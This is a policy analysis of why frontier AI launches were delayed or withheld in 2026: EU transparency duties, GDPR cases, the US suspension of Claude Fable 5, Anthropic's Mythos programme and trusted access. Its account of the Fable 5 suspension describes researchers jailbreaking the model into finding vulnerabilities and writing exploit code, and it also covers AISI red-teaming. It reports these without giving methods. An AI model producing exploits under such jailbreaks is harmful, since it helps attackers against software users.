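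Compliance improved as enforcement approached. By 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and judged that another 20 were missing. It graded 38 of the 39 and gave most a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. Most said they used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version. Because the archive changes, a publisher can't tell from such a summary whether its pages were in the training data.

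The count of 20 is less certain than the count of 39, and the Lab calls its analysis preliminary. Developers can sometimes cover several related models with one summary. For example, the Lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI might not need a second one if Luna is Sol's base model. The Lab may also have missed some summaries, since it found Google's and Anthropic's only after a lot of manual searching. Copyright owners, whom the summaries were meant to help, get little use from ones that are this hard to find.

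The missing summaries suggest that this duty didn't set launch dates, at least before enforcement began. OpenAI, Google and Mistral all launched without the detail the template required, so they can't have been waiting to finish it. This reasoning doesn't extend to the Model Report, because it goes to the AI Office and outsiders may never see it in full.

There is also little sign that the AI Act as a whole has delayed launches. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the British research organisation GovAI, covered 375 releases by four American companies. It found that data-protection law had delayed launches, but found no strong evidence that the AI Act had. The data end in May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the Act against these models. The study also measures delays relative to the United States, so it would not include a launch that a company postponed everywhere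 to finish a European document. Neither GovAI nor the AI Accountability Lab reports a launch that was postponed because a required document was late.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both.

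The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

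The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that this was a minor jailbreak. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order did very little to limit attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and its account doesn't include the government's reasoning.

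In the weeks before the launch, US officials, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Passing those tests did not protect Anthropic when a narrower jailbreak turned up after launch. The company objected that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since it knew of no developer whose safeguards could resist every jailbreak.

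Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for slightly longer.

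Trump's executive order of 2 June said that it did not authorise preclearance of new models. Within the month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described something close to preclearance when he said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes his post).

People disagreed about the government's motives. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute with the Pentagon, and some critics saw the order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, couldn't tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Kahn reports that Peter Girnus, a security researcher, blamed Anthropic for describing its models as so dangerous that "eventually a government takes you at your word".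 Officials could have taken the Amazon report seriously and also acted faster because they disliked the company.

Anthropic didn't object to the government being able to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to define that power in law, with a fair and transparent process. The EU comes closer to this because the AI Act lists what the Commission can request and allows for discussion first. The American order took effect immediately and gave no technical reasons, so Anthropic couldn't have prepared for it by completing a checklist.

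The episode may still delay later launches. Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It set no minimum period for these tests.

The June suspension has also given lawyers another question to settle in advance. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but it would have had to verify the nationality of a very large number of people, most of whom only wanted help with ordinary work. It would also have had to store sensitive records about them, which would have raised privacy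 concerns for its lawyers.

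## Later launches in the European Union

A model can launch in the United States and reach Europeans weeks later, or never. This extra wait is useful evidence about the causes of delay because the developer has already finished the model and is serving it to Americans. The cause must be specific to Europe, such as a law, a missing language, or too few chips for the additional users.

GovAI researchers studied 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and counted how many reached the EU or the UK later than the US, or not at all. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each case.

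The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. That is about 41 and 26 releases, or 67 together, close to the study's total of 68 cases, so a model that was late in both places probably counts twice. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main, though not necessarily the only, cause of 56 cases. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product, and the remaining three are in neither group. Data protection was the most common regulatory obstacle, especially when a company wanted to train on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face more trouble than text models.

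GovAI found that Europeans rarely had to wait for the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. People in the UK never had to wait for it. People in the EU waited 71 days for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, but EU developers could use the model through the API as soon as Americans could.

This suggests that Anthropic had no general objection to Europeans using the model. An app collects conversations directly from the public, while an API usually involves another business, which takes on some of the privacy duties. Anthropic may also have needed more time for ordinary product work on the app.

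### The questions about Bard

The EU's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK kept a very similar law after leaving the EU. Both laws require a company to have a legal ground for using personal data. AI developers often rely on "legitimate interests", which means they must have a genuine purpose, need the data for it, and show that people's rights don't outweigh it. For risky uses, they must also write a data protection impact assessment.

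Regulators don't normally approve a product in advance, but they can order a company to stop using data. A company that launches while a regulator still has serious questions therefore risks having to withdraw the product. Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) takes the lead in supervising both.

Google's chatbot Bard was available in the US, the UK and many other countries by June 2023, according to CoinGeek's *Google Bard launch in EU blocked after Irish data watchdog opposition*. In May, Google had told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it intended to launch Bard in the EU in June. Silicon Republic reported that the DPC still had no detailed briefing or impact assessment in the week the launch was due. The DPC sent Google detailed questions, and Google paused the launch.

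Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July, about four weeks late. It had added clearer notices about how it used and stored data, and had let users opt out of having their conversations reviewed. It also agreed to send the DPC a report after three months, according to The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023).

The DPC's questions explain those four weeks, but EU users had already waited months longer than people elsewhere. Google may have expected legal trouble, and it may also have wanted to add more languages first. Google's *Bard's latest update* announced German and Spanish, among others, on the same day as the European launch. Bard also launched in Brazil that day. Meyer's (2023) *Google brings Bard A.I. to Europe and Brazil* points out that Brazil's privacy law is designed to align with the GDPR, which fits the legal explanation, but Brazilians also benefited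 from the new languages.

British users had Bard throughout the dispute. On 15 June, two days after news of the Irish objection broke, Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO (2023), wrote to Google to ask for Bard's impact assessments, Google's assessments of its legitimate interests, and a list of the sources of personal data used to train PaLM 2, the model behind Bard. Google had until 6 July to reply. The Irish regulator had a similar law and wanted some of the same documents, but it asked for them before Bard launched in the EU.

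### Meta's posts and pictures

In March 2024, Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its models on posts that adults in the EU had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. From 22 May, it sent Europeans more than two billion notices with a link to an objection form. Training was due to start on 26 June, and the privacy group Noyb argued that it would break the GDPR, according to Silicon Republic.

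On behalf of Europe's privacy regulators, the DPC asked Meta to delay, and Meta announced a pause on 14 June. The ICO (2024) had also asked for a pause in Britain. Meta had the same plan in both places and stopped on the same day, so comparing the two restarts is a good test of how much enforcement matters.

In Britain, Meta made it easier for people to object and gave them longer to do so. On 13 September, three months after the pause, the ICO confirmed that Meta would resume its plans. Training was due to begin in the following weeks.

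The EU took much longer. In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, for a formal opinion on AI models. The board issued it in December. Meta then revised its plans, and the DPC collected comments from the other regulators and made further recommendations. According to the DPC (2025), the new start date was 27 May 2025, 11 months after the original.

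Those 11 months were the delay to the training, not how long Europeans waited for Meta's AI assistant. Meta's position, as Fratta (2024) explained in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, was that without local information it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", so it couldn't launch the assistant there yet. But by Meta's own account, the DPC had asked it to delay training on the posts, not to withhold an assistant trained on other data, so delaying the assistant was Meta's decision.

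In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model from the EU. A multimodal model handles images, audio or video as well as text. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the decision also covered future multimodal models, and that European companies wouldn't be able to use them under Meta's open licence. Meta still planned to offer a text-only Llama in the EU. The Decoder's *Meta's future open-source AI models won't launch in the EU for now* said the decision would probably block or delay some features of products such as Meta's smart glasses in Europe.

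In its statement, Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" but didn't specify its concerns, as ITPro noted in *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. It named no regulatory demand that it could meet and gave no date when the wait would end. With Bard, by contrast, the public knew what the DPC was missing and what Google changed.

Apple had announced a similar step in June 2024, when it held back Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) links that delay to the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to rivals. Because this kind of rule applies to the device and its software, a developer could have a safe model and no legal problems with its training data, and still have to wait while lawyers work out which features it must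 share with competitors.

### Law, lobbying or an unfinished product

Companies have reason to exaggerate the effect of regulation, because lawmakers may relax privacy law if voters think it is keeping new technology from them. In a post first published four days before Meta's pause, Fratta asked whether Europe wanted "to watch as the rest of the world benefits". Axios thought that withholding Llama set up a showdown with regulators. By mid-2026, the European Parliament was considering changes to make the EU's data rules more workable for AI, according to Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*.

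The evidence is strongest for Bard and for Meta's training pause, because regulators confirmed that they had intervened. For multimodal Llama, the evidence is mostly Meta's own statements. The decision alone doesn't show whether Meta faced a real legal risk, wanted to put pressure on the EU, or both.

A company loses little by blaming a regulator, but it may not want to admit that its app is unfinished or that it is short of chips. GovAI relied on public sources, so its count of 56 regulatory cases is probably somewhat too high. But regulation would still be the main cause of more than half of the 68 cases unless GovAI had misjudged at least 22 of the 56.

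Of the four companies, Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and about 15% in the UK. Regulators had more to object to because Meta wanted to train on social media posts. Meta may also have been more willing than its rivals to hold products back. Fratta complained that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. If that is true, similar law didn't stop every company in the same way.

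The wording of the law also isn't the whole explanation, as the gap between the EU and the UK shows. GovAI attributes the gap to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how privacy law applies to language models. The Meta case fits both explanations. The EU process was also slower because the DPC had to consult other regulators, while the ICO could decide alone. Translation could account for some of the gap too, since a company can launch in Britain without translating anything.

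Delays have also become less common, even though the GDPR applied throughout the period. GovAI found no late EU or UK launches among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that companies had built up their legal teams and had more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators had made their expectations clearer. Some models still reached only selected organisations under trusted access, and in June the US government's order cut Europeans off from Fable 5. GovAI thinks American national security concerns may now limit Europeans' access more than European regulation does.

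### What the waits changed

The DPC said in its 2025 statement that its work with AI companies had led several of them to add safeguards before launching in the EU. Meta made its objection form easier to use, gave people more notice, and told them how to make old posts private. It also updated its risk assessments and its measures for removing identifying details and for filtering training data and model output.

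Not all of this came from the 11-month wait. Meta had begun sending the 2024 notices on the DPC's list before the pause, though they may still have resulted from the DPC's review, which started in March. The longer notice period mattered more, because people who objected before training began could keep their posts out of the model.

Privacy campaigners thought Meta should use people's posts only if those people had agreed, but Meta kept its plan to use them unless people objected. Open Rights Group's *ICO fails UK Meta users* criticised the ICO for letting training go ahead on these terms. The campaigners saw Britain's shorter wait as a sign of weak enforcement. The ICO stressed that it had "not provided regulatory approval" and that Meta was responsible for complying with the law, according to Nation.Cymru's *Meta to begin training AI on public posts*.

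John Lidiard, who co-wrote the GovAI study, wants policymakers to count delayed access as a downside when they design and apply AI rules. This is reasonable, but they would need to weigh it against what each delay achieved. Bard's four-week delay led to clearer notices and a new privacy setting, which seems worth the short wait. It is much harder to say what Europeans gained when Meta withheld multimodal Llama, because the company never specified the problem. Delays can also affect products meant to protect people. Taylor Wessing quotes a Meta executive who complained that European regulation could slow "the launch of safety and integrity tools".

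A privacy review doesn't have to delay a launch if it starts early enough. Google gave the DPC only a few weeks' notice of Bard, so the review was almost certain to run past the planned date. LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 about training it planned to start in early November, which left about eight months for a review that could run alongside its other preparations. The DPC says it identified risks and LinkedIn changed its plan. The DPC now encourages companies to come to it early, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024*. But early notice can't guarantee a launch on time when regulators haven't agreed on what the law requires. Meta, for example, gave about three months' notice and still launched 11 months late.

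### The AI Act since August 2026

Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* that the GovAI study ended before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and that its researchers warned enforcement could create new barriers.

Companies might also hold a product back because of a law that doesn't apply to it yet. Taylor Wessing linked a delay by OpenAI to the AI Act in 2024, before the Act's duties for general-purpose models had begun. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act caused delays, but a company's worries about a future law may leave no public record.

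Satariano and Kang's *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* describes the Act as facing enforcement delays and needing updates to keep up with the technology. A company that expects little enforcement has less reason to hold back a model, but that expectation could change quickly if the Commission restricted a model or imposed a large fine.

The UK has similar privacy law to the EU but isn't subject to the Act, so comparing launch dates in the two could help show whether the Act is causing delays. If a model launched on the same day in the US and the UK but later in the EU, the Act would be a plausible cause. Bard followed the same pattern in 2023 because of a privacy regulator's questions, however, so researchers would also need to know whether the DPC had objected.

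## Models and features announced but withheld on safety grounds

Meta kept multimodal Llama out of Europe, but people elsewhere could still use it. Developers have also announced models and features and then withheld them from the public everywhere, usually citing safety. These cases are useful but limited evidence of whether safety delays launches. The product already exists and the company has explained the wait, but it often had another reason to wait.

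### From GPT-2 to Sora

All four of the early cases come from OpenAI.

| Model or feature | Announced | Wider release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019, to everyone | 38 weeks |
| Sora | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024, to paying subscribers in many countries | 43 weeks |
| Voice Engine | 29 March 2024 | None a year later | Over a year |
| Advanced voice mode | 13 May 2024 | 24 September 2024, to paying subscribers in many countries | 19 weeks |

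GPT-2 was a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only the smallest version at first, followed by two larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. A developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so this staged release let OpenAI watch for misuse of a weak version before publishing a stronger one. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied possible misuse, and OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and withholding the full model offered little protection because two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy in August.

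Voice Engine copies a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI worried about impersonation, especially in an election year, so it gave the tool only to a few partners, who had to get each speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. It also urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers. OpenAI was therefore waiting partly for other institutions to adapt, which it couldn't speed up much.

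OpenAI's Sora generates video from text. In February 2024 the company gave it to red-teamers and some artists and filmmakers, and said it had safety work to do before a wider release. In October the company's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, gave a longer list of remaining work, which included improving the model, preventing impersonation and finding more computing power. The version released in December was much faster than the February one. It put a watermark on videos and restricted uploads of pictures of people. OpenAI paused sign-ups on the first day because of heavy demand.

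Advanced voice mode lets users talk to ChatGPT and get spoken replies almost instantly. OpenAI planned a small trial for late June 2024, then postponed it by a month. It wanted to make the model better at detecting and refusing certain content, and to prepare its systems to serve millions of people without slowing the replies. More than 100 outside red-teamers tested the model, and OpenAI limited it to preset voices. The trial began on 30 July.

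Cost can't explain the first GPT-2 delay, because other people would run the model on their own computers. It can't easily explain Voice Engine either, because OpenAI was already using the same technology for ChatGPT's preset voices and withheld only the ability to copy new ones. The reasons for the Sora and voice mode delays are much less clear, since OpenAI cited both safety and capacity and never revealed which work it finished last.

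### Claude Mythos from February to June 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after the 24-hour review. The public learned of the model about a month later, when an error in the company's publishing system exposed a draft blog post. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning about a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

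Anthropic announced the model on 7 April with a programme for defenders, described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine.

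Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to release other models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It intended to try these safeguards first on a less capable Opus model.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need strong safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, all other developers had "yet to develop". A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards.

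The statement of 2 June is hard to take literally. Anthropic says that by 5 June, people in a public bug bounty had made about 100,000 attempts to break very similar safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8. The company may have meant that its safeguards weren't yet precise enough, or it may have published outdated text.

Fable 5's cyber safeguards start with a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. If a request is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Programmers using the API get a refusal unless they have chosen to switch to another model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that at least 95% of early sessions ran without a switch to another model.

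Anthropic also used an automated attacker to test the safeguards on a set of short hacking tasks. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of them and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, but Fable 5 only 5%. But testers at Britain's AISI got Fable 5 to answer single questions about attacks within a few hours. After about two more days, they got it to carry out several steps of harmful work, though they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long task. AISI described its testing window as "compressed", and it was still testing when Anthropic launched the model.

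### Was Fable 5 the withheld model?

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview, the model it withheld in April, to the public. In its June system card, Anthropic calls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two configurations of "a new large language model". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* is therefore not quite right to treat Fable 5 as a public version of Mythos Preview.

Mythos 5 is closely related to Mythos Preview, at least in what it can do. An earlier announcement on the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, calls Mythos 5 "the latest update for Mythos Preview". AISI found that the two performed similarly on its cyber tests. On one of Anthropic's tests, in which models try to exploit known flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have trained Mythos 5 from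 scratch or continued training Mythos Preview, and neither description makes clear which.

The length of the hold depends on whether it is measured for Mythos Preview or for its class of model. In October, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic first had "Mythos-class models" in February and didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards. The headline gave the delay as four months. The claim is accurate for the class of model, though the time from first internal use to the release of Fable 5 was three and a half months (105 days). The hold on Mythos Preview itself never ended.

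Even three and a half months overstates the delay caused by the decision to withhold. On 24 February staff had only an early version, which Anthropic would have needed some weeks to finish and test even for an ordinary launch. By 7 April it had a complete system card and a version that partners could use, so a general launch that day seems technically possible. Fable 5 came nine weeks later. Some partners had already had the model for several weeks by April, so the delay might be closer to twelve weeks.

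Anthropic also had to finish the new model during those weeks. If it completed Mythos 5 only in late May, Fable 5 couldn't have come out much earlier, even if the safeguards had been ready. The hold would still have been real, because without it the public could have had Mythos Preview in the meantime.

### Safety or cost?

A week after the April announcement, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether talk of danger was "a cover story for a lack of compute" or simply marketing. The question was fair, because the draft that leaked in March had described the model as expensive to run and needing work to become more efficient. Amodei has denied that a shortage of resources was the reason for withholding it.

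The cyber findings show that Anthropic had a serious reason to worry. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux fixed the flaws that Anthropic reported, so at least those were real. AISI, which ran independent tests, judged that both Mythos models could attack small, poorly defended company networks once they had a way in. Platformer, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, also asked outside experts. One of them, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called Project Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary". thezvi's *Claude Mythos* adds that false claims would soon have backfired because so many large companies could check them. None of this rules out a shortage of chips as another reason for withholding Mythos.

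Anthropic could have had enough computing power for the partner programme but too little to serve the public. It promised partners up to $100 million in free use, which is some evidence that it wasn't desperate for computing power. But at the model's price of $125 per million output tokens, $100 million buys at most 800 billion tokens. DeepSeek's service generated that many in under five days in February 2025.

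The leaked draft is the best evidence for the cost explanation because Anthropic wrote it before anyone had accused the company of hiding a shortage. It shows that Anthropic saw efficiency as a problem to solve, but not that the company would have released the model once it was cheap enough. Anthropic also warned of the cyber risks in the same draft.

The prices also fit the cost explanation, up to a point.

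| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | $25 | $125 | Project participants, after the free credits |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | $10 | $50 | The public |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | $10 | $50 | Vetted partners |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | $8 | $40 | Vetted organisations |

The price fell by 60% between April and June. Anthropic may have made the new model much cheaper to run, which would mean the efficiency work mattered. It may also have accepted a smaller profit, or expected savings from serving many more users at once. The price cut doesn't show how much costs fell, especially since the April price was for 50 partners with free credits and may have had little to do with costs.

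Capacity was still a concern in June, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 anyway. According to maxrave.dev's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, bringing a Mythos-class model to general use*, some subscriptions included the model only until 22 June, after which customers might have to pay for their use unless Anthropic had enough capacity to extend the offer. Anthropic could have done something similar in April, with a high price and strict limits, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 when it ran out of GPUs. A shortage of chips is normally a reason to ration a model by price, but the April programme rationed it by who the customer was.

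The two June versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, are clearer evidence of a safety motive because cost can't explain why Anthropic treated them differently. They have the same weights and the same price, but Anthropic sold one of them only to vetted partners. As with Voice Engine, the company was already serving the model widely and withheld only a dangerous part of what it could do. The safety concern was therefore real in June, which makes it more believable that it was also real in April.

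Anthropic's statements about timing call for more caution, because the two executives who made them had an interest in doing so. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Amodei, answering a critic in October, wrote that the company had likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. He presumably meant a lead over rivals' products, since Anthropic's own staff used Mythos throughout the wait.

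In a less prominent but more persuasive remark in the June system card, Anthropic wrote that it had concentrated on making its classifiers robust and broad "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would make them more precise afterwards. It accepted that Fable 5 would wrongly block more harmless requests in exchange for an earlier launch. Anthropic would have had no reason to make this trade if it had been waiting for chips, because improving the classifiers would not have delayed the launch. So just before the launch, the safeguards were probably what was holding it up.

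Safety may not have been the deciding factor for the whole nine-week wait. If, for example, Anthropic could have afforded to serve a Mythos-class model to the public from 12 May, safety would account for the last four weeks, and either safety or cost alone would have prevented a launch in the first five. Anthropic hasn't published the date from which it could have afforded to do so.

### GPT-6 Astra

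OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, 27 days after warning that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and two days after confirming that it had. The public version refuses advanced hacking tasks, and OpenAI kept the full cyber abilities for a small group of vetted testers. Unlike Anthropic, which had retired Mythos Preview in favour of a successor, OpenAI released the model it had warned about under the same name.

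Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although its policy didn't require it to. thezvi found this alarming because the company already knew about the model when it issued the latest version of that policy. OpenAI's rules did require it to protect Astra before launching it, so Astra is better evidence that a written policy can delay a release, although OpenAI wrote and interpreted the policy itself.

It's hard to say how many of the 27 days were a delay. OpenAI didn't miss a public launch date, and it admitted that it also needed time to add capacity. The wait was less than half as long as the nine weeks for Mythos, but OpenAI had more to build on. By June it had a scheme that gave unrestricted versions of its cyber models only to vetted researchers, governments and companies, according to Axios. It had also seen how Anthropic split Fable 5 from Mythos 5. The shorter wait doesn't prove that OpenAI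 was better prepared, because a less careful company would also have been quicker. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Trusted access as a middle course

Both companies ended up giving the public a model that refuses the most dangerous work and vetted organisations one that doesn't. Anthropic did this again on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

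Trusted access relies on checking the customer as well as the request. A security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find a flaw in software and write code that exploits it. A classifier that checks only the request must allow both or block both. Anthropic chose to block such requests in Fable 5 even when they could serve defence, but it offers verified customers a way to bypass the block. Its expanded Cyber Verification Program, launched on 6 October, has three tiers of access, and the original Glasswing members moved to one called Specialized Access. Life scientists have a separate programme.

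Developers also monitor what trusted customers do. Anthropic keeps 30 days of data by default for this purpose. When a bank uses a Mythos model to examine its own systems, that data may amount to a list of the bank's weaknesses. Anthropic has therefore designed a version of the monitoring that keeps the data on the customer's systems, but as of mid-November customers were still waiting for it.

The main benefit of withholding a powerful model is that defenders can use it to look for flaws before attackers have one as good. By early June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In April, Stamos estimated that models anyone can download would catch up at finding bugs in about six months. That estimate now looks roughly right, since in October, according to Constantin, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting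 flaws.

Anthropic says that the slow part is now checking, reporting and fixing the flaws that the models find. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may suddenly get hundreds of reports, each needing a careful fix, and users remain exposed until they install the fixes. Six months of early access is worth much less if the repairs take a year.

A common objection is that trusted access favours large incumbents. Big Technology asked who benefits when the most capable models go to "a handful of companies that already dominate the industry". In April, Microsoft and Google could examine their products with Mythos Preview, but a small rival with similar products couldn't. In June such a rival got Fable 5, but for most security work it was really getting Opus 4.8. Large customers may reasonably prefer to buy software from a company whose code the better model has already checked.

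It makes sense to start with large companies because a flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more people than a flaw in a little-known program, and a developer can vet 50 organisations much faster than 50,000. Anthropic limited the partners' use of Mythos Preview to cybersecurity, so in principle they couldn't use it for general product development. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups and invited open-source maintainers to apply. Its June expansion brought in organisations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

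These measures reduce the unfairness without removing it. About 200 organisations had access after the June expansion, but Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands will probably need the most advanced tools. The October tiers should help, but a hospital with two computer technicians is less likely to complete an application than a bank with a large security department, even though the hospital may need the help more.

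The company that chooses the customers also gains power. In Platformer's article, the journalist Kelsey Piper pointed out that a private company now had powerful ways to attack almost every well-known piece of software. Anthropic's staff had the model before any partner did and could use it for their own research as well as security. Governments may want a say in who gets access next, as the US government did when it approved the first 20 or so partners for GPT-5.6, but neither they nor the companies are obviously neutral judges of who counts as a defender.

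A developer can reach more people by sharing a model's results without sharing the model. Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans customers' code and suggests repairs, now runs on Mythos 5.2. A small company could use it to benefit from the restricted model without being able to instruct the model freely. Anthropic would still need to check that customers own the code they submit, since a list of flaws in someone else's software would be just as useful to an attacker.

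## How the interval has changed since GPT-4

OpenAI launched GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its pretraining. Between GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, it launched five other numbered versions, or about one launch every eight weeks. The wait between pretraining and launch has probably become shorter, at least at OpenAI, but frequent launches are poor evidence for this, let alone for a drop to a few weeks. Developers have published few of the dates needed to measure the change.

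### The public dates

An empty cell in the table means the date is unknown. "Internal" marks the first known use by the developer's staff, and "outside" marks the first known access by an evaluator or partner.

| Model | End of pretraining | First internal use or outside access | Announcement | General availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | Summer 2022, outside (Microsoft) | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023, for paying subscribers |
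| GPT-4o | | Early March 2024, outside | 13 May 2024 | 13 May 2024, without the new voice mode |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | January to April 2024 (inferred) | | June 2024 | June 2024 |
| o1-preview | | 3 September 2024, outside | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
| GPT-5 | | 10 July 2025, outside | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 22 September 2025, outside | 29 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 |
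| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 13 November 2025, outside | 24 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | | Several weeks before launch, outside (customers) | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 24 January 2026, outside | 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | 24 February 2026, internal | 7 April 2026 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | By late March 2026 (reported) | 2 April 2026, outside | 23 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 |
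| Claude Fable 5 | | | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 26 June 2026 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | By late July 2026, internal (inferred) | 3 September 2026 | Within days, for paying subscribers |
| GPT-6 Sol | | | 22 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 in Chat, for paying subscribers |

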